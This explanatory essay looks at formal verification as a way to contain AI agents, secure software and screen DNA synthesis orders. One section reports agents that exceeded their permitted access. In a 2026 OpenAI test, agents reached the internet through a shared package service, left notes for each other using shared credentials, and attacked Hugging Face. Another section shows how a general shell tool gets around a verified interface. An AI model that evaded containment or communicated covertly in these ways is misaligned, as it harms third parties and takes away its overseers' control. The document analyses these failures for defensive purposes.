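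With the barrier in place, the AI used these instead. It recorded each opened document as a tool call, so the rule "every tool called is approved" came to mean "every document opened is approved". The rule worked even though it labeled documents as tools.

Without the barrier, the AI could see from the program that documents and tools were different, so it left the list of tool calls empty. The rule "every tool called is approved" was then vacuously true because there were no tool calls to check. The specification put no limit on which documents the agent could open.

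The gates missed this mistake because they damaged other parts of the proof, which then failed as expected. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list in a rule can be non-empty at some point in a run. That would catch this mistake, but it would not catch a rule that uses the wrong list if that list can have items in it. It would be safer for a person to read the rule alongside the program and work out what the rule would stop. Readers cannot tell from the word "verified" that this review is necessary.

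### What one general command does

The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. Suppose someone adds a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent types, to the approved list. The agent asks to read /home/anna/diary.txt, and the framework refuses. The agent then calls the shell with a command that prints the same file. The framework confirms that the shell is an approved tool and records a tool call, not a read. The proof is still correct because every recorded read is inside the workspace, even though the agent has now read a file outside it.

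A model of everything the shell can do would include reading any file on the computer, so the proof would fail. Engineers could instead run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't see Anna's files. But the protection would then come from the sandbox, which engineers usually test and audit but don't formally verify. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the core of Linux, disclosed in April 2026, that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend using both a verified framework and a sandbox.

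An agent that fills in forms may work well with four types of action, but one that writes software needs to run what it has written. Even a narrow-looking action such as "run the tests" lets the agent do anything it could do in a shell if it also writes the tests. For programming agents, the typed interface will often have to go around the whole sandbox, so it can limit only the actions that leave the sandbox.

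### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were in this position in July 2026, when the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to reveal the models' full abilities. According to its technical report on the incident, each run had its own isolated container, and the intended design gave agents tools such as a shell and a browser while controlling their network access separately. The runs in the incident had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages.

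From 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. By 13 July, they had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for a way to pass the test. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

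Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of how the agents got out therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which had the security company CrowdStrike help validate its main findings.

The isolation from the internet failed because it covered only direct connections. OpenAI concluded that blocking these was not enough when agents could reach and exploit shared services with indirect paths to the outside. In Moon and Varshney's terms, effect exclusivity did not hold. A model of the environment would have represented a message to the package service as a request for software, but agents could also make the real service contact the internet. The break-in shows that one of their theorem's assumptions can fail in a system built to contain agents. It doesn't refute the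 theorem, because nobody had verified this environment with their method.

The isolation between agents failed for a different reason. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the package service, and in May some of them began using these to leave notes for one another, without needing to exploit any flaw. A rule that let agents use the package service would have allowed this, so the gap was in the specification, and effect exclusivity would not have helped.

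A better specification would require that nothing an agent does in one run can affect what an agent sees in another. Checking that rule means comparing different runs, whereas Π covers only one step of one run. Engineers could instead use a stricter rule that can be checked one step at a time, such as forbidding every run to write to storage that another run can read. OpenAI made a narrower repair on 5 and 6 July, removing the shared credentials from new runs and blocking some of the service's functions, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to leave notes.

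If OpenAI had used a narrower interface, copying a fixed set of packages into each container beforehand, the agents would have had no live package service to attack or write on. That would have closed both routes, though it would have been somewhat less convenient. The container would still have been part of the trusted base, and some agents did gain full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.

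The incident also supports Moon and Varshney's decision to ignore the AI's goals. The agents seem to have been trying to pass a test that was partly impossible. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Few people would have predicted that unsolvable test questions would lead to a break-in at another company, but a proof about the boundary wouldn't have depended on that prediction.

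Changing the agents' behaviour gives weaker protection. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. But even if that had cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven, any one of the seven could still have shared a way out with the rest.

Moon and Varshney are less convincing when they argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. The theorem itself doesn't weaken, because it already allows for every possible action. But a more capable agent is better at finding routes around the interface, so effect exclusivity becomes harder to maintain. Moon and Varshney reply that engineers can trace and fix such gaps, though at OpenAI the agents found the gap first.

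OpenAI has since made the boundary much simpler. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet, citing the limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. This makes effect exclusivity easier to defend, because there are fewer connections to model, but does not prove it. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The weaknesses they found included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming training.

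OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a plan that combines alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures should make a breach much shorter than the one in July, but 35 seconds is long enough to send more than four gigabytes of data over a one-gigabit connection.

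## Cyberoffense and the record of verified software

OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in ordinary software. Many cyberattacks, by criminal gangs and AI agents alike, depend on flaws like this. Formal verification can prove that some kinds of flaw are absent. Engineers have verified working systems since at least 2009, so there is a long record of what the proofs did and didn't prevent.

### Why software is the best case

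The water tank's proof was about an equation, which real water might not obey. But a verifier can reason about a program itself, because the programming language has exact rules for what each line does. Some of the most important security properties are also very short.

Heartbleed was a flaw that researchers found in 2014 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A computer could send a server a short message, state the message's length and ask for it back. The server never checked the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive that byte plus thousands more from neighbouring memory, which might hold passwords or secret keys. If the message has L bytes and the program copies n bytes, the missing rule is n ≤ L. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) note in *The HACMS program* that the attack left no trace, so a server's owners couldn't tell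 afterwards whether anyone had used it.

This rule is part of memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes outside the memory reserved for the data it is handling. Writing outside that memory can be even worse than reading outside it. In 2011, researchers made a song file that played perfectly on a PC but let them take over a car through its CD player, because extra data in the file overflowed the space the player had reserved.

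Isolation is another property with an exact definition. Suppose programs A and B share a computer, and A must not learn B's secrets. Write s ≈ t if states s and t of the computer look the same to A. Roughly, isolation requires that if s ≈ t, and one step takes s to s′ and t to t′, then s′ ≈ t′. By induction, A sees the same things whichever secret B holds, however long the computer runs. Pérez-Acle's theorem rules out certifying every program that keeps a secret, but a proof about one operating system needs to cover only that system.

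Neither rule depends on who the attacker is. A proof that n ≤ L for every possible message holds whether the sender is an amateur or an AI far better at hacking than any person, but the AI can still attack something the proof does not cover.

### A verified kernel and a drone

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a proof that its C code did only what its specification allowed. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly two person-years to design and write. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Later proofs covered confidentiality and integrity, meaning that programs can't read or change data without permission.

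That is about 2.3 person-years for every thousand lines. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines, so at the same rate a proof would take about 70,000 person-years. Verifying everything was impractical, so engineers had to choose small, critical parts.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, then tested whether such methods would stop real hackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme assumed attackers who knew everything about a vehicle's design and had all its source code, but had no physical access to it. DARPA cared most about remote attacks because an attacker can use them on many vehicles at once. The programme also assumed the hardware worked correctly.

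The programme first gave a red team of professional hackers six weeks with the original vehicles. The team found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. The new version had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and they proved three things about it:

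- It is memory safe.
- It drops every message that is malformed or doesn't carry the right credentials.
- Every proper message that reaches it eventually has an effect on the motors.

The same red team had another six weeks, again with the source code, and could not break in. A DARPA expert thought the quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

This is good evidence, but six weeks without a break-in doesn't prove that the software is secure. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of formal methods, because the original quadcopter had no security at all. Just requiring credentials would have stopped the first attack. The trial can't separate the effect of the proofs from that of competent security engineering. The new software also lacked some functions at that stage, with about 80 per cent of the satellite navigation in place.

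The code was almost ten times as long as seL4, but the programme's first phase lasted only 18 months. The researchers saved effort by proving less about each line. They wrote much of the software in Ivory, a new language whose compiler produces only memory-safe C, so they didn't have to prove memory safety separately for each program. Proving that the flight software always does exactly what its designers want would have been a far larger job.

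Later versions used seL4 to keep programs apart. In these trials the red team started with full control of a Linux system on board and still couldn't reach the flight controls. These trials resemble the problem of containing an AI agent more closely than the first one did, because the attacker starts inside the system.

HACMS researchers went on to work with Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots, and with other vehicles. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, calls their approach a "cyber-retrofit", like strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Engineers leave most of the old software alone and put verified barriers around its parts. The US Congress was impressed enough to direct the Defense Department to study the programme's methods. But verified code still took far more labour than ordinary programming, so it remained a tiny fraction of all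 software.

### What a proof costs now

AI is changing how much work it takes to verify software. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could take a written specification and produce both a program and a proof that the program meets it, a task they call vericoding. If the proof checker rejects the result, the model sees the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in total.

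One task is to add two numbers written in binary. The specification requires that the output contain only zeros and ones, and that its value equal the sum of the inputs. The model can use any method of addition. If the specification omitted the second requirement, a program that always returned 0 would pass with a valid proof.

Tegmark, a co-author, presented the results in a talk. Models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust (using the verification tool Verus) and 27 per cent in Lean. These figures aren't a fair comparison of the languages, because about 4,000 of the 6,368 Lean tasks had no version in the other two. Most tasks also involved a single function, whereas an operating system has thousands that depend on one another.

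Tegmark also reported that the success rate on the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The 96 per cent figure includes every program solved by at least one of several models. The best single model reached about 89 per cent, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). That is still a large improvement, but the benchmark supplies the specification, and the model only has to restore missing hints for the checker.

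Those results are more than a year old, and in 2026 AI moved from short exercises to some of the longest proofs in mathematics. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents produced it in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

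Both projects started from proofs that people had already found, so the agents had a rough outline to follow. But verification engineers usually have a similar advantage, because programmers tend to know why their code should work. The length and interdependence of a proof therefore seem to be much smaller obstacles than they were when the seL4 proof took 20 person-years.

For software, this largely answers Dickson's claim that AI's help would come too late. His doubts were about models and specifications, and a program needs no separate model of its own logic. It still needs a specification, and specifications are unusually easy to check in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2, and anyone can check that a formal version matches that sentence. The specification of seL4 ran to about 4,900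 lines, which makes it much harder to check.

Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their own benchmark that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost conditions when an AI translated them between languages, and others were incomplete when people wrote them. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, makes the similar point that AI-written proofs in Lean depend heavily on how the theorem is stated, and that checking the statement often takes a human expert. The post contrasts this with an attack that recovers secret keys, which anyone can check by running the code.

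A proof checker can't check whether the specification is the right one. Tegmark said in his talk that his group was verifying Signal, a messaging app. If the group succeeds, someone will still have to read the specification and decide whether it includes everything users mean by a private conversation.

### How verified systems have failed

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which keep data consistent across several computers. Some crashed servers, and others made them return wrong answers. None was in the protocols whose correctness the designers had proved. Most occurred where verified code relied on unverified code for tasks such as reading a file or receiving a message, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools.

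This study supports both sides. The proofs worked as intended, since the verified parts held up under a determined search for bugs. But a crash in an unverified part would still have affected the people using those systems.

An error in the verification tool is the easiest of these problems to reduce. The Computing Community Consortium points out that a buffer overflow in a C program is simple to define, but detecting every one automatically takes a sophisticated tool, and a bug in that tool could void the guarantee. Proof assistants such as Lean avoid this by passing every proof to a small, separate checker.

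Wrong specifications are harder to deal with. Researchers had proved the security of the handshake that starts a protected Wi-Fi connection years before Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack on it in 2017. The proof established that the handshake kept the encryption key secret, but nobody had specified when a device should install the key. The attack didn't reveal the key. It made a device install the same key twice, which reset a counter whose values must never repeat and let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic.

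Hardware is another gap. The isolation rule compares what program A can see, but the definition of a state usually leaves out time. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. It takes slightly longer when the first letter is right, so an attacker who can measure the delay can find the letters one by one. This takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, while trying every password could take about 209 billion. The program might still meet its specification, since it accepts the right password and rejects all others.

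A side channel is a route by which information leaks through something the designers didn't treat as an output. In 2018, researchers showed that most modern processors have side channels. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and another program can detect them by timing its own memory requests. An attack called Spectre uses these traces and could let one program read another's secrets even if neither program has a bug.

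Rowhammer breaks a proof's assumptions more directly. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, and repeatedly reading one row can disturb the charges in the next row until a bit flips. A program that may access only its own memory can therefore change memory that belongs to something else. If the flipped bit is part of the access permissions, a verified kernel will enforce the wrong ones.

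Engineers can respond to each of these. They can write programs whose running time doesn't depend on secrets, prove that property, and buy memory that corrects errors. Each response adds something the model had left out. But researchers discovered the physical effects first and improved the models later, and a capable AI might find the next effect before they do. Fisher and colleagues' trials provide no evidence on this, because hardware attacks were out of scope.

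### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Security proofs also rest on assumptions about mathematics. A typical proof in cryptography shows that anyone who could break a system could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. People believe they are because many clever people have tried to solve them and failed.

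Suppose a proof shows that the chance of breaking a system is at most 1,000 times the chance of solving the underlying problem with the same computing power. If the best known method solves the problem with probability 10⁻³⁰, the bound is 10⁻²⁷ and the system looks extremely safe. If someone then finds a method that works one time in a thousand, the bound rises to 1 and the proof no longer guarantees any security, even though every step is still correct.

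On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the algorithms have. Program verification would not have removed them, because even a verified implementation has the weaknesses of the algorithm it implements.

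The two companies had already told the US government, which issued warnings on 2 December. The next day, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported. The public record is thin:

| Question | Public answer |
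|---|---|
| Which algorithms have the weaknesses? | Withheld; the NCSC says only that they are in current use |
| How do the attacks work? | Withheld |
| When did the companies find them? | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| How much computing power would an attack take? | No figure published |
| Would an attacker need a quantum computer? | Whitehouse declined to say |
| Do the weaknesses affect the US post-quantum standards? | No |
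| Are they an immediate threat to the public? | No, according to the companies and both governments |

Post-quantum cryptography uses newer algorithms that should resist quantum computers, which could in theory quickly solve some of the mathematical problems that older algorithms rely on. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that chose the new algorithms, says it remains confident in them and wants organisations to switch much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

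Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that two unnamed sources told the Financial Times that the findings didn't compromise RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on. But *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post in which Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needed replacing. Both accounts could be true, since a cautious person might replace a whole family of algorithms after learning of a weakness in one. Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic curves, and its price fell by about 15 per cent in a day, although there was no public evidence that anyone could use the findings to steal bitcoins.

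Official advice doesn't settle the question either. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US networks to remove several common encryption methods, but did not claim that anyone had broken them. It suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). That would be odd advice if RSA were completely broken, but it is only weak evidence that RSA is not.

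Public results show that AI has found mathematical weaknesses in algorithms people still rely on, and that human cryptographers had not published these weaknesses. They do not show that AI has refuted a particular security proof. They do weaken the argument that an algorithm is secure because many experts have tried and failed to break it, since those experts were human and had limited time.

Some earlier findings are easier to judge because Anthropic published them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

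On 30 November, the company released four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. One describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack those standards, and the other three support their security (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, so it is not a practical threat. Anthropic and OpenAI say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated. But Anthropic also said the results lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattices the standards use. Switching to post-quantum cryptography therefore replaces one unproved assumption with another that currently looks much better. Engineers can hedge by combining an old algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

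This also matters for the wider GSAI proposal, whose plan for checking what a distant server is running depends on a chip that signs a fingerprint of the program. Anyone who could forge the signature could run a different program and pass the check. A new algorithm could replace the forgeable signatures, but it would not protect encrypted messages that adversaries already have. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to decrypt it later.

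Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The remaining systems may take years to switch. The NCSC still wants the highest-priority ones to do so by the end of 2030, and a US executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

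Most attackers don't need new mathematics, because ordinary software has plenty of bugs. Researchers and companies now report tens of thousands of new vulnerabilities every year. In 2012 the total was about 8,000, and more than 42 per cent of those had public exploits (ready-made attacks that anyone could copy), according to IBM figures that Fisher and colleagues cite.

Criminals also sell exploits in kits, so buyers don't have to find their own. One kit from 2010 combined attacks on ten vulnerabilities. An AI model that can find and exploit flaws could help unskilled attackers in the same way, and it wouldn't be limited to flaws that others had already found.

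Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but a maintainer still has to write each fix and every user has to install it. *AI Security Priorities* lists cost, distribution, integration and organisational capacity as reasons existing fixes go unused.

AI companies know that this delay is dangerous. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter predicting more frequent and more complicated AI attacks in the coming months. The letter describes a "defenders' window" in which AI could help repair weaknesses that have built up over years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers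 ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Such restrictions give defenders more time only until someone else builds or steals a similar model.

Verification could give defenders an advantage that patching can't. Suppose a program has 50 memory errors. A defender who finds and fixes 49 of them is still vulnerable, because the attacker needs only one. A proof of memory safety rules out all 50, and any others that nobody has noticed. If AI makes such proofs easy to produce, defenders gain more than attackers do from the same progress, at least for the properties they have proved. Dickson's worry about lateness also applies to installation. Even if the proofs arrive in time, verified software protects nobody until people install it, and organisations that are slow to install a patch will probably be slower still to replace a whole program.

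### Old code, stolen keys and deceived staff

Much of the world's software is old and was not written with proofs in mind. Bursuc and colleagues mention a security flaw in Bash, a standard Unix program, that went undiscovered for 25 years. Such code often has no specification, and the people who knew what it was supposed to do may have retired. AI can infer a specification from the program, but it may then write the bug into the specification, a problem that Moon and Varshney's information barrier was meant to prevent. It is usually more realistic to retrofit the old program by running it inside a verified partition, so that a break-in can spread only through the connections engineers have allowed.

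Stolen credentials are a more basic problem. Tegmark and Omohundro's example of an easy specification was that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials, and a thief who logs in with somebody's password satisfies it. The HACMS quadcopter provably ignores messages without the right credentials and provably acts on every proper message that reaches it. That second guarantee would also cover messages from an attacker who stole the operator's key.

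Fisher and colleagues say that their work deals only with programming errors, and that designers must also worry about problems such as weak passwords, poor configuration and careless or malicious users. Most data breaches come from human error, according to IBM figures that Paoletto (2026) cites in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Human error covers much more than being deceived, but an AI that writes convincing emails or imitates a colleague's voice can produce more of it.

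Boundary rules can still limit the damage from one deceived employee. A system can require two people to approve a large payment, or give each employee access to only a few files, and engineers can prove that the software enforces these rules. But someone must be able to grant access and change the limits, and no proof about the software can establish whether that person has been talking to a real colleague.

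## Bioweapon uplift in screening tests and biological models

Software also controls the machines that make DNA. A customer sends a company a DNA sequence, and a synthesiser builds the molecule. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, call synthesis a choke point. An AI system can help someone design a dangerous protein, but somebody still has to make it. Many companies therefore screen orders, and advocates of formal guarantees have suggested proving that a synthesiser can't make dangerous things.

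The debate mixes up three claims:

- A synthesiser refuses every order that matches an entry on a fixed list.
- A synthesiser refuses every order for a harmful sequence.
- An AI system never gives useful help to someone who wants to make a bioweapon.

Advocates have made both of the claims about synthesisers. Some versions of the proposal cover only certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted more: a proof, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. The four coverage questions have different answers for each claim:

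| Question | Refuses listed sequences | Refuses harmful sequences | AI gives attackers no useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone write the property? | Yes, once experts agree on a list | Only for a few well-understood functions | Only in terms that nobody can calculate |
| Is there a sound model? | Yes, because the proof needs no biology | Not yet | No |
| Does every route pass through the interface? | Only if every synthesiser screens | Only if every synthesiser screens | No, because people have other sources of advice |
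| Can anyone find the proof? | Yes, with existing tools | Not without a sound model | No |

### Matching orders against a list

Suppose each entry on the list is a stretch of k letters. An order of n letters contains n − k + 1 such stretches, and the synthesiser must refuse the order if any of them is on the list. A program can check them one after another. The proof that it checks every stretch is an induction like the one for the water tank. After i steps, the program has checked the first i stretches, so after n − k + 1 steps it has checked them all.

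This proof doesn't depend on what any sequence does in a living body, so Dickson's doubts about modelling biology don't apply. It can also cover every possible list, so experts can update the list without a new proof. But it would hold even if the list were bad or empty.

SecureDNA, a screening system launched in 2022, lets a synthesiser compare orders with a database of hazards while keeping both secret. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) formally analyses part of it, using a tool that searches every essentially different way the computers' exchange of messages could go, including those in which an attacker interferes. The designers intended the synthesiser and the database to confirm each other's identity. The tool proved that the synthesiser could confirm the database's identity, but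 found a case in which the database could not confirm the synthesiser's.

The flaw weakened one of the protections that keep the hazard list secret. Cryptographers had already proved the underlying mathematics secure, but their proofs didn't cover this part of the system. Sherman and colleagues fixed the flaw by having each side sign a message that includes both identities, and proved that the new version meets both goals in their model. SecureDNA adopted the fix, which took about five lines of code. Sherman and colleagues didn't analyze the biology behind the hazard list or search the software for ordinary bugs.

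Real screening also needs exceptions, because some laboratories have good reasons to order dangerous sequences. In SecureDNA, a biosafety officer can give a customer a digital token that permits certain orders. The rule then becomes "refuse every listed order unless the customer holds a valid token", which is still easy to write, but somebody could deceive the officer into issuing a token.

The harder problem is that a proof about one synthesiser doesn't constrain the others. Laboratories can own benchtop synthesisers, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that these bypass the checks that DNA companies run. It recommends building tamper-resistant screening into the devices, along with user authorisation, audits and regular updates. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed something similar in 2023. Such measures would bring synthetic DNA much closer to effect exclusivity, but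 only if every manufacturer adopted them and the hardware withstood tampering by its owner.

### Deciding what is dangerous

Someone also has to decide what to put on the list. Most genes in even a very dangerous bacterium have little to do with the danger, so listing all of them would cause many false alarms, but a shorter list might leave out a gene that matters.

*Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of four screening tools on about 1.1 million sequences. The tools agreed on 80.5 per cent of all sequences, but on only 52.8 per cent of those from regulated pathogens and toxins. They contradicted each other on 8.5 per cent of this second group. For most of the others on which they didn't agree, there wasn't enough evidence to decide.

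A consortium of DNA companies, tool developers and scientists then began writing a shared set of rules. The first version of the rules cut the number of disputed sequences by 44.3 per cent for controlled viruses and by 10.7 per cent overall. The tools' developers have updated their software to match. Experts improved the specification by reviewing the evidence and settling their disagreements.

The rules still don't include general criteria for judging what a sequence does, although the consortium made these a priority for 2026. Palya and Nelson (2026), in *ADAPT*, say the field has no workable definition of a sequence of concern. They propose a five-year research programme, costing $65 million to $80 million, that would begin by writing one. The definition would draw on several kinds of evidence, such as whether a pathogen needs the sequence to cause disease.

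A longer list can't replace such a definition. Proteins are chains built from 20 standard amino acids, so there are 20⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10⁹⁷, possible chains of 75. Even if only one in 10¹¹ could perform some harmful function, a complete list would need more than 10⁸⁶ entries. Nature has produced only a tiny fraction of these proteins, but AI design tools can produce working proteins very different from natural ones. A guarantee against all harmful sequences therefore has to refer to what a sequence does.

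### A whole body or a patch of membrane

The whole-body simulation that Dickson asks for would have to cover years of a person's life. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He adds that about 40 per cent of the RNA in humans is still unknown.

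Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't need to predict the course of an illness. A virus must enter a cell before it can reproduce, so showing that it can't enter a human cell is enough to show that it can't infect one. Her test would pair every protein that the virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, scientists would model a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius and check whether the viral protein could help the virus get in. If a virus had ten proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds of surface protein, this would take 30,000 small models.

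This is a good answer to the claim that only a whole-body simulation would work. The test is a sound over-approximation if it never misses a way into the cell, even if it wrongly rejects many harmless viruses. That is hard to achieve because influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, and some viruses need several of their proteins to work together, so checking proteins in pairs would not be enough. The programs that predict how proteins bind would also need a proved limit on their errors. They learn from laboratory data, and nobody has proved such a limit for unfamiliar proteins.

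The test would also block some useful medicine, as Ammann acknowledges. Many gene therapies use a modified virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. The virus would fail the test because it has to enter human cells.

Ammann therefore suggests a less restrictive version. Scientists would look for an antibody, a protein that can neutralise a threat, for each viral protein that might help a virus enter cells. Synthesisers would refuse only the sequences for which no antibody works. Hospitals could make the antibodies on demand, and a monitoring system would check the environment for the threats. She says this is too hard now but might become possible with help from AI.

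This version could let gene therapies through, but it would need a different proof. People's safety would depend on whether the antibodies work in patients and whether hospitals can make enough of them in time. The proof would therefore have to model human bodies and health systems, which the simpler test did not require.

Both versions also leave out some important harms. A toxin can poison someone without a virus entering any cell. A wheat or cattle pathogen could pass a test that covers only human cells, yet US guidance asks companies to consider harm to animals and plants as well as people. Ammann could add more species, but each would need its own set of surface proteins, and toxins would need separate tests for the different ways they act. Her reply makes a guarantee about human viruses more plausible, but it doesn't show that a guarantee could plausibly cover every harmful sequence.

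Screening researchers have begun to narrow the problem in a similar way. In *Beyond sequence similarity*, Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) point out that a screener only has to determine whether it can confidently rule out one particular harmful function, not everything a protein does. If it can't, the order goes to a human expert. They would start with toxins, which scientists understand relatively well, and then move on to the proteins that viruses use to enter cells. Ammann's test targets these entry proteins but omits toxins.

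NTI's *Risky Business* describes a related idea. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, built a proof of concept that screens requests to AI protein-design tools before anyone orders DNA. The check covers only proteins that bind to other proteins with important functions, such as those key to human health.

Both approaches treat harm as a set of particular functions, which makes it much easier to specify. But the screeners that Abel and colleagues have in mind for the near term are classifiers trained on examples. Researchers can measure such a classifier's error rate, but they have no proof that it never misses one of these functions.

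### How well screening works

Existing screeners mostly look for similarity to known threats, and they do this well. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test of six tools on 999 DNA fragments. Every tool flagged at least 95 per cent of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97 per cent of all fragments correctly. A majority vote of the six classified every fragment correctly. Many of the individual tools' errors came from unclear definitions. For instance, official guidance exempts "housekeeping" genes, which do routine work in a cell, but doesn't define them.

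Those dangerous fragments came from natural pathogens. In a harder test, Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that the screening tools of the time didn't reliably detect the new versions. They told the tools' developers, who updated their software. Palya and Nelson report that the weakest tool went from flagging 31 per cent of the redesigned proteins to 99 per cent, and that two others rose from more than 80 per cent to between 97 and 98 per cent. The final average across the tools was 97 per cent, according to Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

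These rates cover only the designs rated by computer as more likely to work, and the researchers didn't make the proteins to check. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins, suggested that the AI tools it tested may not be able to change a protein enough to escape the updated screeners while keeping it working.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then gave four updated screening tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. But the researchers expect sequence-based screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and they say no tool that predicts function is ready for use.

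This is strong evidence that screening helps and that developers can fix a weakness once they know about it. But the 97 per cent detection rate is an average over examples the researchers chose, and an attacker would not pick an order at random from that set. However, a flagged order leads to checks on the customer, so someone who keeps trying runs a high risk of getting caught.

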